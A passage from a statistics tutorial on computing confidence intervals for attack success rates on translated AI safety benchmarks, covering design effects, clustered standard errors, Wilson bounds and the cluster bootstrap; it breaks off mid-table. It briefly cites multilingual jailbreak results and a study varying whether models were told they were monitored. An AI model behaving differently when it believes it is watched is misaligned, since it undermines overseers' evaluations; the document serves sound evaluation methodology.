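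### Estimating ρ from a table of zeros and ones

The simplest way to estimate the correlation is to count pairs of outcomes from the same seed. With ten languages, each seed has 45 pairs, so 300 seeds have 13,500. If outcomes were independent, both would be successes in 4% of pairs (0.2 × 0.2), or 540. In the invented dataset, both are successes in 1,188 pairs, or 8.8%. The correlation is the excess divided by the variance of one outcome, or (0.088 − 0.04) / 0.16 = 0.3.

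The usual method splits the variance into a part between seeds and a part within them, and ρ is the share that lies between seeds. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, set out a version for yes-or-no results. They used it for repeated runs of programming problems, but it works equally well with languages as the columns:

1. For each seed, calculate the share of its L variants that succeeded.
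2. Multiply each share by one minus itself, average the results over all seeds, and multiply by L / (L − 1). This is the variance within seeds.
3. Calculate the variance of the seeds' shares and subtract the within-seed variance divided by L. This is the variance between seeds.
4. Divide the variance between seeds by the sum of the two variances.

Step 3 includes the subtraction because shares based on ten responses would differ somewhat even if all seeds had the same underlying success rate. In the invented dataset, the within-seed variance is 0.112 and the variance of the shares is 0.0592. Subtracting 0.112 / 10 = 0.0112 leaves a between-seed variance of 0.048, which as a fraction of the total variance is 0.048 / (0.048 + 0.112) = 0.3.

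The precision of the ρ estimate depends mainly on the number of seeds. The seven rows printed earlier have shares of 0, 0.9, 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, which give a ρ of 0.57. Without seed 2, ρ drops to 0.08. Zhou and colleagues tested the method by estimating ρ on half of their 99 problems and comparing the result with the value on the other half. With two or three runs per problem, the average error was about 0.1. An error of that size would noticeably change the effective number in the invented dataset, which is 1,071 if ρ is 0.2 and 652 if it is 0.4.

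Success rates usually differ between languages, and step 2 counts those gaps as disagreement within seeds. The resulting ρ is somewhat lower than the typical correlation between two languages. It is still the right value for the pooled rate, because the textbook variance p × (1 − p) includes the same gaps. Comparing two languages requires the correlation between those two columns instead. Mixed-effects models often give a correlation on the log-odds scale, which shouldn't be used in this formula.

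If some translations are missing, L varies from seed to seed. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* reports Kish's approximation, which uses the average number of variants as L. This works well when few translations are missing, but it understates the design effect when cluster sizes are very uneven, because the large clusters contribute most of the responses. If half the seeds have 2 variants and half have 18, the average of 10 gives a design effect of 3.7 at ρ = 0.3, but the correct value is 5.6. The correct value comes from replacing L with the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by the sum of the cluster sizes, which is 16.4 here.

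### Measured values

A reader can also calculate the design effect from published standard errors by squaring the ratio of the correct standard error to the naive one. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports both for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. One of them, MGSM, is structured like a translated safety benchmark, with 250 school mathematics problems in each of ten languages, or 2,500 items in total. Its naive standard error was 0.86 percentage points, and its clustered standard error was 1.62.

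The ratio of 1.62 to 0.86 is 1.88, and its square is about 3.5. The 2,500 answers were therefore equivalent to about 700 independent ones. Solving 1 + 9ρ = 3.5 gives a ρ of about 0.28, very close to the value in the invented dataset.

The other two benchmarks test reading comprehension, with several questions about each passage. The number of questions varies between passages, so the values of ρ below are approximate.

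| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Design effect | Effective number | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 1.2 | about 2,850 | about 0.1 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 problems | 3.5 | about 700 | about 0.28 |
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 passages | 9.3 | about 1,040 | about 0.5 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H and gives a less precise average.

MGSM tests mathematics, and refusals may not follow the same pattern as wrong answers. Published correlations between languages on safety benchmarks are hard to find. Kaur reviewed nine public safety disclosures for leading models and found none that described how the responses depended on one another. Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026) accounted for this dependence in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*. They sent 199 harmful prompts, in English and five Indian languages, to four models, with five different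 notes about whether the model was being monitored. This gave 120 responses per original prompt. They grouped the responses by prompt in their regression because treating them as independent would understate the standard errors.

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) may provide the best public data for a direct calculation. They ran all 315 MultiJail seeds in ten languages, ten times each, on 61 combinations of model and sampling settings, and released all 1.9 million responses. Anyone could apply the four steps above to those responses.

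Two of the original MultiJail figures for ChatGPT, the average unsafe rate (10.19%) and the share of seeds with at least one unsafe answer (44.76%), allow a rough estimate of ρ. If the languages had equal rates and the seeds' underlying rates followed a beta distribution (a flexible curve for proportions), a ρ of about 0.16 would reproduce both figures. The languages' rates were not equal, since Bengali's was 28%, so this is only a guide to the order of magnitude.

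When planning a benchmark in ten languages, an analyst could reasonably try correlations between languages of 0.15 to 0.3, which give design effects of about 2.4 to 3.7. Once the results are in, the analyst should replace this guess with an estimate for each model, because the correlation varies between models. A model that complies with every prompt in some language, as Llama-3.1-8B did in Yoruba, has a lower correlation than one whose refusals depend on content in every language.

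A low ρ can result from bad translations. If a translation loses the harmful meaning, the model's response has little to do with the seed, and the formula counts it as new evidence. Native speakers rated 945 MultiJail translations for Zhang and colleagues and found 40 of them poor or unintelligible. Errors like these can increase the effective number of observations while making the benchmark worse.

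### Different claims, different effective numbers

The figure of 811 applies only to the pooled rate. Within a single language, no two responses share a seed, so the design effect is 1 and the effective number of observations is 300.

For a difference between two languages, the correlation helps. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance:

variance of the difference = (2 × σ² / m) × (1 − ρ)

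With two independent samples of 300 responses, the difference in means would have a variance of 2 × σ² / m. Relative to that, the design effect is 1 − ρ, or 0.7, so the 300 responses in each language estimate the difference as precisely as 429 independent ones would. The standard error of the difference is 2.7 points instead of 3.3.

| Claim about seeds like these | Responses used | Design effect | Effective number |
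|---|---|---|---|
| Average rate over ten languages | 3,000 | 3.7 | 811 |
| Rate in one language | 300 | 1 | 300 |
| Difference between two languages | 300 in each | 0.7 | 429 in each |

A higher ρ makes the pooled rate less precise and the difference between languages more precise. If ρ were 0.6, the effective number of observations would be 469 for the pooled rate and 750 in each language for the comparison. An analyst who applies the same design effect to every result in a paper will therefore get intervals for the comparisons that are much too wide.

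*Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, has 2,400 responses in groups of 20 that share a prompt. The measured correlation within groups, ρ, is 0.258, which gives a design effect of 5.90. For comparisons between different sets of prompts, the responses are therefore equivalent to 407 independent observations. The study does not apply this correction to comparisons between models, because every model received the same prompts, which makes those comparisons more precise.

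None of these numbers applies to a claim about only these 300 seeds, because the choice of seeds then adds no uncertainty.

The effective number of observations summarises precision and is not a count. Kaur advises against entering it into exact binomial formulas, which require a whole number of independent trials.

### Planning: seeds or languages

Suppose the developers of the invented benchmark can collect another 3,000 responses. Translating the existing seeds into ten more languages would raise the design effect to 6.7 and the effective number from 811 to 896. Writing 300 more seeds and using the same ten languages would leave the design effect at 3.7 and double the effective number to 1,622. Adding languages also changes the quantity being estimated, since the pooled rate becomes an average over 20 languages.

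This comparison counts only responses, and seeds cost more than that. Someone has to write each new request and check that it differs from the others. Zhou and colleagues derive the most precise design for a fixed budget with repeated runs, and the same formula holds for languages:

best number of languages = √( ((1 − ρ) / ρ) × (cost of a seed / cost of one more variant) )

The cost of a variant includes translating, checking and running it, and grading the response. If ρ is 0.3 and writing a seed costs as much as ten variants, the best number of languages per seed is √(2.33 × 10), or about five. Ten languages would be best only if a seed cost as much as 43 variants.

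Using too many languages increases the standard error only slightly, however. If a seed costs as much as ten variants, a benchmark in ten languages has a standard error only about 6% larger than one in five languages with the same budget. Developers usually add languages because they want to know the rate in each language people use. That is a good enough reason to accept the 6% increase, but they should not present the extra languages as a larger sample.

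### Planning: repeated responses

A third option is to send each variant to the model more than once. Two responses to the same variant share the seed, the language and the exact wording, so they agree more than two translations do. Write ρ′ for their correlation and R for the number of responses per variant. The variance of a seed's average then has three parts:

σ² × ( ρ + (ρ′ − ρ) / L + (1 − ρ′) / (L × R) )

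The first part comes from overall differences between seeds, the second from effects specific to a seed in a particular language that persist across repeats, and the third from randomness in the model's responses. Repeating each item reduces only the third part.

Suppose ρ′ is 0.6. This is close to the 0.58 implied by the earlier example of 90 seeds that succeed two times out of three, and to the median chance-corrected agreement of 0.59 that Zhang and colleagues found when they compared the same model at different sampling settings on MultiJail. With ten languages and one response per variant, the three parts are 0.30, 0.03 and 0.04, which sum to 0.37, as before. A second response to every variant halves the last part.

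| Use of 3,000 more responses | Effective number for the pooled rate |
|---|---|
| None | 811 |
| A second response to every variant | 857 |
| Ten more languages | 896 |
| 300 more seeds | 1,622 |

Unlimited repeats would bring the effective number to 909.

Zhou and colleagues found a similar limit in practice. They ran 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, five times each under two prompts, at a temperature of 0.3. For the median model, ρ′ was 0.744, and on average a model passed or failed about 80% of the problems on all five runs. Even unlimited runs would have narrowed the median model's interval by only 14%, and no model's interval by more than 23%. Pooling all the runs as if they were independent gave an interval about half as wide as it should be for new problems and about twice as wide as it should be for those 99 problems.

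Another set of measurements seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) distinguishes data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, from prediction noise, which comes from the model's sampling of its answers. Across many benchmarks, he found that prediction noise was usually larger. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, each answered about 1,000 times by each model, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half that from prediction noise.

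The two results are compatible because Wang measured differences between pairs of models, whereas Zhou and colleagues measured single scores. Models of similar ability tend to get the same questions wrong, so most of the data noise cancels when their scores are subtracted. Prediction noise doesn't cancel, because each model's answers are sampled separately, but averaging over repeats reduces it. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, comparing models question by question and averaging over repeats lowered the smallest detectable difference from about 12 percentage points to between 2 and 4.

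The same reasoning applies to languages. With ρ = 0.3 and ρ′ = 0.6, the standard errors in the invented dataset are:

| Responses per variant | Pooled rate | Difference between two languages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.40 points | 2.7 points |
| 2 | 1.37 points | 2.3 points |
| No limit | 1.33 points | 1.8 points |

Repeats hardly improve the precision of the pooled rate, but they can make a comparison between languages about a third more precise. They are probably most useful for languages with little training data, because Zhang and colleagues found that models' responses to the same prompt varied most from run to run in those languages. Whatever the budget, two or three responses per variant on a sample of the seeds are enough to estimate ρ′ and decide whether more would help.

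Results need careful reporting when a model answers each prompt several times. Kaur cites the model card for Claude 2, a 2023 Anthropic model. The developers sampled five responses to each of 328 test prompts, or 1,640 in total, and 4 of the prompts drew at least one response more harmful than a standard refusal. The card doesn't give the number of harmful responses, so a reader can't work out how often a user would receive one.

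Lowering the temperature to 0 is no substitute for sampling repeated responses to each prompt. In an example by Miller, the prompts' success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance of a single response's score is 1/4, of which 1/12 comes from differences between prompts and 1/6 from sampling. Temperature 0 rounds every probability to 0 or 1, which removes the sampling part but raises the part between prompts from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance stays the same, and repeated responses can no longer reduce any of it.

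### Planning: judges

Part of the budget could also go to grading. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) examined scores on AILuminate, a safety benchmark, with a panel of model judges. Differences between judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and all components involving judges accounted for 73%. A design with somewhat fewer items and more judges had a standard error 9% smaller than one with 141 items and one judge on the same budget.

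The extra grades have to come from different judges, because a judge that misreads a response once will usually misread it again. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) asked the same model to grade the same item ten times. On one benchmark, the ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings, depending on the model and the instructions.

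## Calculating an interval for an attack success rate

Each claim about the invented dataset needs its own calculation. The table lists five claims with their 95% intervals, and the rest of the section explains how to calculate each interval.

| Claim | What the interval is based on | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rate in one language, for seeds like these | 300 separate responses | 15.9% to 24.9% |
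| Average over these ten languages, for seeds like these | variation between 300 seed averages | 17.2% to 22.8% |
| Average over languages in general, for seeds like these | variation between seeds and between languages | about 15% to 25% |
| Average for these seeds in these languages | variation between repeated responses, two per variant | 19.4% to 20.6% |
| Share of seeds that succeed in at least one of the ten languages | 300 seeds, each a yes or a no | 54.4% to 65.4% |

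### One language

The 300 responses in a single language come from different seeds, so the ordinary methods for a percentage apply without adjustment. The Wilson interval, named after the statistician who published it in 1927, is usually a better choice than the textbook formula:

centre = (p + z² / 2n) / (1 + z² / n)

margin = z × √( p(1 − p) / n + z² / 4n² ) / (1 + z² / n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of responses, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval contains every possible true rate within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, where the standard error is calculated from that true rate instead of the observed one. For 60 successes in 300 responses, the interval is 15.9% to 24.9%, close to the textbook interval of 15.5% to 24.5%.

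The difference between the textbook and Wilson intervals matters at low rates. ChatGPT gave 2 unsafe answers to the 315 English prompts in MultiJail. The textbook interval for that rate is −0.2% to 1.5%, which includes impossible negative values, while the Wilson interval is 0.2% to 2.3%.

Simulations support the Wilson interval for small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested several methods on simulated results with known true rates. The textbook interval relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which justifies using a bell curve for averages. With 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, while the Wilson interval stayed close to 95%. The Clopper-Pearson interval, an exact method, tended to be wider than necessary. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*,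 also recommends Wilson for yes-or-no results on 15 to 100 items, and reports no statistics below 15.

If the model answers each prompt several times, the analyst should average the answers to each prompt, then divide the standard deviation of the 300 averages by √300. Entering all the answers into the Wilson formula would treat repeated answers as if they came from new prompts. Arawjo's software includes a Wilson interval adapted to repeated runs, but it has not yet been validated.

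### The average over the ten languages

For the pooled rate, the simplest correct method has three steps:

1. For each seed, calculate the share of its ten variants that succeeded.
2. Average the 300 shares. This is the pooled rate, 20%.
3. Divide the standard deviation of the shares by √300. This is the standard error.

In the invented dataset, the shares have a variance of 0.0592, so their standard deviation is 0.243 and the standard error is 0.243 / 17.3, or 1.40 percentage points. The interval is 20% plus or minus 1.96 × 1.40, which is 17.2% to 22.8%. The naive interval, 18.6% to 21.4%, was about half as wide.

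The method needs no estimate of ρ because the standard deviation of the shares already reflects the correlation between responses. When ten responses agree closely, the shares fall near 0% or 100%, so their standard deviation is larger than when the responses are unrelated and the shares stay near 20%.

Software often uses a clustered standard error instead. Miller gives this formula for evaluations of language models:

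clustered standard error = √( SE² + (1 / n²) × Σ_c Σ_i Σ_j≠i (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄) )

SE is the naive standard error, n is the total number of responses, and s̄ is the pooled rate. The score s_ic is 1 if response i to seed c was a success and 0 if it was not. The triple sum covers every pair of different responses to the same seed, and each pair contributes the product of its two distances from the pooled rate. The product is positive if the responses agree and negative if they disagree:

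| Pair of responses to one seed | Product | Number of pairs | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 1,188 | 760.3 |
| Both fail | (−0.2) × (−0.2) = 0.04 | 9,288 | 371.5 |
| One succeeds and one fails | 0.8 × (−0.2) = −0.16 | 3,024 | −483.8 |
| Total | | 13,500 | 648.0 |

The formula counts each pair in both orders, so the sum is 1,296. Dividing by 3,000² gives 0.000144. Adding the naive part, 0.16 / 3,000 = 0.000053, gives 0.000197. The square root is 0.0140, or 1.40 points again.

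The two standard errors agree because both methods use nearly the same calculation. For one seed, the naive part contains each response's squared deviation from the pooled rate s̄, and the triple sum contains the products of different responses' deviations. Together they equal the square of the seed's summed deviations, which is (10 × (seed average − s̄))². The clustered variance is therefore the sum of (seed average − s̄)² over all seeds, divided by 300². The usual variance formula for seed averages divides by 300 × 299 instead, which makes the standard error 0.17% larger. Many programs apply a similar correction to the clustered formula.

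Neither version assumes that all seeds have the same correlation between their variants. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) notes that the clustered formula still estimates the variance correctly when some clusters are much more uniform than others, whereas a simple mixed-effects model replaces these differences with a single pooled value.

Published papers differ in how they handle translations of the same item. *Do Multi-Turn Conversational Capabilities Carry Over from Text to Speech?* (2026) resamples source conversations and keeps the ten language versions of each one together, which accounts for the clustering. *Choosing the Right Language Mode at Inference Time for Multilingual Reliability* (2026) applies the textbook formula to all the examples in a group of languages. One group consists of Urdu and Yoruba, so the formula counts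 a question that appears in both languages as two independent observations.

An analyst who has only the pooled rate and the design effect can put the effective number of observations into the Wilson formula. With p = 0.20 and n = 811, the interval is 17.4% to 22.9%. The Wilson formula accepts numbers that aren't whole, so Kaur's objection to using the effective number in exact binomial formulas doesn't apply. At 20%, the Wilson interval differs little from the ordinary one. If the pooled rate were 1% and ρ were still 0.3, the ordinary interval would be 0.3% to 1.7% and the Wilson interval 0.5% to 2.0%. The Wilson interval is preferable there because the upper end usually matters most for a safety claim.

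A claim limited to these 300 seeds in these ten languages requires a different calculation and at least two responses per variant. Only differences between responses to the same variant count as noise. If the correlation between such responses is 0.6, as assumed earlier, this part of the variance is 0.16 × 0.4 = 0.064. With 6,000 responses, the standard error is √(0.064 / 6,000), or 0.33 points. The resulting interval, 19.4% to 20.6%, is suitable for what Keller and colleagues call benchmark accuracy.

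### Few seeds

With few seeds, the standard deviation of the seed averages is uncertain. The usual remedy is to replace 1.96 with a larger multiplier from Student's t distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of seeds minus one. The multiplier is 1.97 for 300 seeds and 2.09 for 20.

If the invented benchmark had only 20 seeds in ten languages, with the same rate and correlation, the standard error would be √(0.0592 / 20) = 5.4 points and the interval would be 8.6% to 31.4%. Although there would be 200 responses, the sample size should be judged by the 20 seeds.

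The data are lopsided, and the t multiplier doesn't correct for this. Most seeds have averages near 0 and a few near 1, so a small sample can easily miss the high ones. For scores that range from 0 to 1, Arawjo recommends calculating the interval on the log-odds scale and converting it back. For the 20 seeds, this gives an interval of about 10.9% to 33.7%, which extends further above the estimate than below it.

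Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered standard errors also produced intervals with too little coverage in small samples. The one method that reached its stated coverage at every sample size was a Bayesian model, which combines the data with a prior, a description of which values were plausible beforehand. In their model each cluster has its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution around the overall rate θ:

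cluster's rate ~ Beta( dθ, d(1 − θ) )

The number d controls how similar the clusters are. The correlation within a cluster is 1 / (1 + d), so a correlation of 0.3 corresponds to d = 2.33.

Two details of this test favoured the Bayesian model. Bowyer and colleagues generated the clustered data from the same model they then fitted, with the same priors. Their prior for d also has a median of 0.69, which implies a correlation of 0.59, about twice the value estimated earlier for translated mathematics problems. The prior has little influence with 300 seeds and plenty of successes, but with 20 seeds an analyst should try several priors and report how much the interval changes.

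### Languages in general

For a claim about languages in general, which also has to allow for the choice of languages, the standard tool is two-way clustering, which Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2008), in *Robust Inference with Multi-way Clustering*, developed for economic data such as earnings grouped by both state and year. (This Miller is Douglas Miller, an economist.) For a translated benchmark, the formula is

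variance = seed variance + language variance − row variance

The seed variance is the square of the clustered standard error from above. It includes every pair of responses that share a seed, and the language variance includes every pair that share a language. Adding the two variances counts each response paired with itself twice, since that pair shares both a seed and a language. Subtracting the row variance, which treats every row of the data file as independent, removes the duplicate.

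Suppose the rates in the ten languages have a standard deviation of 6 points. In squared percentage points, the calculation is:

| Part | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Seed variance | 1.40² | 1.97 |
| Language variance | 6² / 10 | 3.60 |
| Row variance, subtracted | 0.73² | 0.53 |
| Total | | 5.04 |

The standard error is √5.04, or about 2.2 points. Cameron and colleagues suggest a t distribution whose degrees of freedom are the smaller number of clusters minus one. With ten languages, there are 9 degrees of freedom and the multiplier is 2.26, so the interval is about 15% to 25%. For a claim about the same 300 seeds in other languages, the interval uses only the language variance and is roughly 15.7% to 24.3%.

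Even the wider interval is probably too narrow. In simulations with 10 clusters in one direction and 100 in the other, Cameron and colleagues found that tests of a regression coefficient gave false positives 9.2% of the time instead of 5%, even when they used the t multiplier. The corresponding 95% intervals therefore contained the true value only about 91% of the time.

When there is little clustering, subtracting the row variance can also leave the estimated total close to zero or negative. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2024), in *Jackknife Inference with Two-Way Clustering*, propose calculating three standard errors (seeds only, languages only, and two-way) and using the largest. In the invented dataset they are 1.4, 1.9 and 2.2 points, so the interval uses the two-way figure.

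MacKinnon and colleagues also recommend the cluster jackknife, which leaves out one cluster at a time, recalculates the estimate, and measures how much the results vary. In their simulations with 15 clusters in one direction and 12 in the other, the conventional tests became much less reliable as cluster sizes grew more unequal, while the reliability of the jackknife tests hardly changed. For a simple average over a complete table, the jackknife gives the same seed and language variances as the calculation above, so it is useful mainly when responses are missing.

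For this claim, adding languages reduces the margin more than adding seeds. Doubling the seeds to 600 would reduce it from about 5.1 points to 4.6, while doubling the languages to 20 would reduce it to 3.8, partly because the multiplier falls to 2.09. Adding seeds was the better choice for the average over ten named languages, so developers should decide which claim they want to make before choosing what to add.

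### Missing responses and language weights

A complete table has one graded response for every seed in every language. If some are missing, the pooled rate no longer equals the average of the seed averages. Suppose half the seeds have 18 graded variants and a success rate of 15%, while the other half have 2 variants and a rate of 25%. The average over seeds is 20%, but the pooled rate is 16%, because nine-tenths of the responses come from the first half. The two rates have different standard errors, which are easy to mix up. Miller's clustered formula gives the one for the 16%, and the standard deviation of the seed averages gives the one for the 20%.

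In a translated benchmark, responses are often missing more in some languages than in others. The pooled rate then gives those languages less weight, and a seed's average depends on which of its translations survived. A safer estimate starts from the rate in each language, p_j, and combines the rates with fixed weights w_j that add up to 1:

estimate = Σ_j w_j × p_j

To find the standard error, first calculate for each seed

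u_i = Σ_j w_j × (y_ij − p_j) / m_j

where y_ij is the outcome for seed i in language j and m_j is the number of graded responses in that language. The sum includes only the languages in which the seed has a response. The standard error is the square root of the sum of all the u_i². With equal weights and no gaps, this gives the familiar 1.40 points. The formula doesn't repair any bias from the missing responses, for example if a model's most harmful answers were the ones that the judge failed to grade.

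*Do Multi-Turn Conversational Capabilities Carry Over from Text to Speech?* handles missing results more strictly. For each comparison within each language, it uses only the conversations with complete results in all the conditions being compared. This keeps the comparison fair, but the results describe only those conversations.

The weight given to each language determines what the overall attack success rate describes. Equal weights suit a claim about how the model performs across a list of languages. Weighting by number of speakers, or better, by the model's actual traffic in each language, suits a claim about what a typical user would encounter.

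The choice of language weights can change the estimate by more than the sampling error. Suppose that English, Spanish, Chinese, Arabic, Hindi and Bengali each have 46 successes in 300 (15.3%), and Thai, Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu each have 81 (27%). The equally weighted rate is 20%. If hypothetical speaker weights put 30% on English, 25% on Chinese and 6% on the last four languages together, the rate falls to 16%, with an interval of about 13% to 19%. Both rates are correct for their own weightings. If a benchmark reports the rate for every language, as Ifebi and colleagues do for Minionese, readers can apply other weights to the estimate, but they need the individual outcomes to recalculate the interval.

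### Success in at least one language

Speaker weights are a poor guide to deliberate misuse, because someone who wants harmful help can try a request in different languages until one works. The any-language rate is the share of seeds that succeed in at least one language.

Each seed contributes a single yes or no to the any-language rate, so the sample size is the number of seeds and no design effect is needed. ChatGPT's any-language rate in MultiJail is 44.76%, or 141 of 315 seeds, with a Wilson interval of 39.4% to 50.3%. In the invented dataset, a beta distribution with ρ = 0.3 implies that about 180 of the 300 seeds (60%) would succeed in at least one of the ten languages, with an interval of 54.4% to 65.4%.

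The any-language rate rises with the number of languages, even if the model is no less safe in the added ones. With a 20% rate in every language, it would be:

| Languages | Average rate | Any-language rate, ρ = 0.3 | Any-language rate if outcomes were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 20% | 31% | 36% |
| 5 | 20% | 48% | 67% |
| 10 | 20% | 60% | 89% |
| 20 | 20% | 70% | 99% |

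Repeated responses in one language have the same effect. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, ran 5,694 safety prompts on the small open model Qwen 2.5 7B, first 5 times each and then 150 times each. The share of unsafe responses was nearly the same, at 7.50% and 7.54%, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe response doubled from 771 to 1,554. A prompt that fails with probability p on each attempt fails at least once in N attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, which approaches 1 as N grows for any p above zero.

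Two any-language rates are therefore comparable only if they come from the same number of languages and the same number of responses per variant, and preferably from the same languages. An analyst can bring a benchmark with L languages down to a smaller number k by averaging over every possible choice of k languages. For a seed with s successes, the share of choices that include at least one success is

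1 − C(L − s, k) / C(L, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Seed 5 in the worked dataset succeeded in three of ten languages, so its value for five languages is 1 − 21/252, or 0.92. The average of these values over the seeds is the any-five-language rate, and their standard deviation divided by √300 is its standard error.

Grading errors also accumulate across a seed's translations. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of safe responses as harmful, and the errors are independent, a seed with ten safe responses has a 9.6% chance of counting as a success. If a high any-language rate depends on many seeds with only one success each, those successes need checking by hand.

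### Rates near zero

Very low rates are now common. Neuwinger and colleagues report that the open model gpt-oss gave harmful help 0.1% of the time in Arabic and 0.3% in Bengali. Their evaluation set has at most 3,000 translated harmful prompts per language, from 200 seeds. A rate of 0.1% therefore means fewer than five successful attacks, all of which could come from one seed.

Suppose a model gives no harmful help in any of the 3,000 responses in the invented benchmark. Every seed average is zero, so the clustered standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, even though the true rate may be above zero. The correlation can't be estimated, because its formula becomes zero divided by zero.

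For n independent trials without a success, the upper 95% bound is the rate at which such a clean result would have a 5% chance:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3 / n

Kaur cites a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand for this kind of bound. With n = 3,000 it is 0.1%, and with n = 300 it is 1%. (Software that reports a two-sided interval usually puts only 2.5% in each tail, which raises the second figure to 1.2%.)

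The bound of 1% holds whatever the correlation. None of the 300 seeds succeeded in any language, so with 95% confidence the any-language rate for seeds like these is at most 1%. The average rate can't be higher than the any-language rate, since every success in some language belongs to a seed that succeeds in at least one. The same bound therefore applies to the average. A lower bound needs an assumption about how the successes would be distributed:

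| Assumption | Upper 95% bound on the average rate |
|---|---|
| All 3,000 responses are independent | 0.10% |
| Seeds' rates follow a beta distribution, with ρ = 0.3 | 0.23% |
| The effective number is 811 | 0.37% |
| Only the seeds are independent | 1.0% |

The 1% bound is cautious, because the average could be that high only if every seed that succeeds does so in all ten languages. The true bound may well be lower, but the clean data can't show how much lower. A value of ρ from another model is weak support for a lower bound, because a very safe model's few failures may be confined to single languages or may come from rare requests that work in every language. It is best to report the 1% bound and state the assumption behind any smaller figure.

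The problem remains when there is a single success. With one success in 3,000 responses, the clustered standard error is 0.033 percentage points, and the ordinary interval has an upper end of 0.10%. The upper bound for a model with one known failure would then be a tenth of the cautious bound for a model with none. Counting seeds instead of responses avoids this contradiction, because 1 successful seed in 300 gives an exact upper bound of about 1.6%.

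The number of seeds also limits what a clean result can show about very rare failures. Kaur compares how likely the result would be under two possible harm rates, such as 0.1% and 0.05%. With 300 independent trials, a clean result is 0.86 times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower one, so it hardly helps distinguish them. With 3,000, it would be 0.22 times as likely, which is fairly strong evidence for the lower rate. Counting translations as independent trials therefore makes a nearly uninformative result look like fairly strong evidence.

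A model with a few failures can have the same rounded score as a model with none. In *AIR-BENCH Live*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both had a safety score of 1.00 over 2,680 prompts in four languages. A score of 0.995 also rounds to 1.00, and could include up to 13 fully compliant answers. Even with no such answers, the upper bound on the rate of full compliance would be about 0.45% based on the 670 original prompts, compared with 0.11% if all 2,680 prompts were independent.

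## Using the bootstrap when prompts share a seed

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by recalculating a result on thousands of random redraws of the data. It needs no formula for the standard error, so it works for results such as the ratio of two attack success rates or the rank of a language. In a translated benchmark, the analyst has to redraw each seed prompt with all its translations, because redrawing single responses reproduces the naive interval, which treats responses as independent.

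### How the bootstrap works

Repeating the study many times with new prompts would show directly how much a result varies. This is rarely practical, so the bootstrap treats the existing sample as if it were the population and draws new samples from it.

In *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, Hesterberg (2014) describes a student who timed the commercials in ten random half-hours on basic cable channels and found an average of 9.21 minutes. To bootstrap that average, we draw ten values at random from the ten, returning each value before the next draw. Some half-hours will appear two or three times and others not at all. We average the ten drawn values and repeat the procedure 10,000 times. The standard deviation of the 10,000 averages, 0.42 minutes, is the bootstrap standard error. The percentile interval is the range of the middle 95% of the averages, from 8.38 to 9.99 minutes.

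The bootstrap should redraw the data in the same way they were collected. Here the student drew ten half-hours separately from a large supply, so the bootstrap also makes ten separate draws.

### Drawing whole seeds

In the invented dataset, the separate draws are the 300 seeds, and each seed brings ten responses with it. The cluster bootstrap therefore works as follows:

1. Draw 300 seeds at random from the 300, with replacement.
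2. Keep all ten responses of every drawn seed. If a seed comes up twice, include its ten responses twice.
3. Calculate the statistic, such as the pooled attack success rate, on the resulting 3,000 responses.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 some thousands of times and save every result.
5. Sort the results and read off the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

In pseudocode:

```
repeat 10,000 times:
    drawn = 300 seeds chosen with replacement
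    table = empty
    for each seed in drawn:
        add its ten responses to table, under a new seed number
    save statistic(table)
sort the saved values
interval = 250th value to 9,750th value
```

The new seed numbers matter for any statistic that groups responses by seed, such as the any-language rate. Without them, the program would merge two copies of a seed into one.

For the pooled rate, the standard error is 1.40 points and the interval is about 17.3% to 22.8%, nearly the same as the formula's 17.2% to 22.8%. Each end of the interval would shift between runs by about 0.1 points with 1,000 redraws and about 0.04 points with 10,000. The same method suits any benchmark whose items share a source. A re-analysis of the mathematics benchmark GSM-Symbolic used it with question templates as the clusters.

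### Drawing rows, or languages within seeds

Many bootstrap programs draw rows of the data file by default. Each of the 3,000 draws then has an independent 20% chance of being a success, so the number of successes has a standard deviation of √(3,000 × 0.16) = 21.9. Dividing by 3,000 gives a standard error of 0.73 percentage points for the success rate, the same as the naive standard error. Drawing rows treats the nine successes from seed 2 in the worked dataset as if they came from nine unrelated prompts, whereas drawing seeds includes or excludes all nine together.

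It may seem more thorough to draw seeds first and then draw ten responses with replacement within each drawn seed. This is the hierarchical bootstrap. McCullagh (2000), in *Resampling and exchangeable arrays*, derived the variance that several such schemes give for an average of data in blocks. His formulas give these standard errors for the invented dataset:

| What the analyst redraws | Standard error of the pooled rate |
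|---|---|
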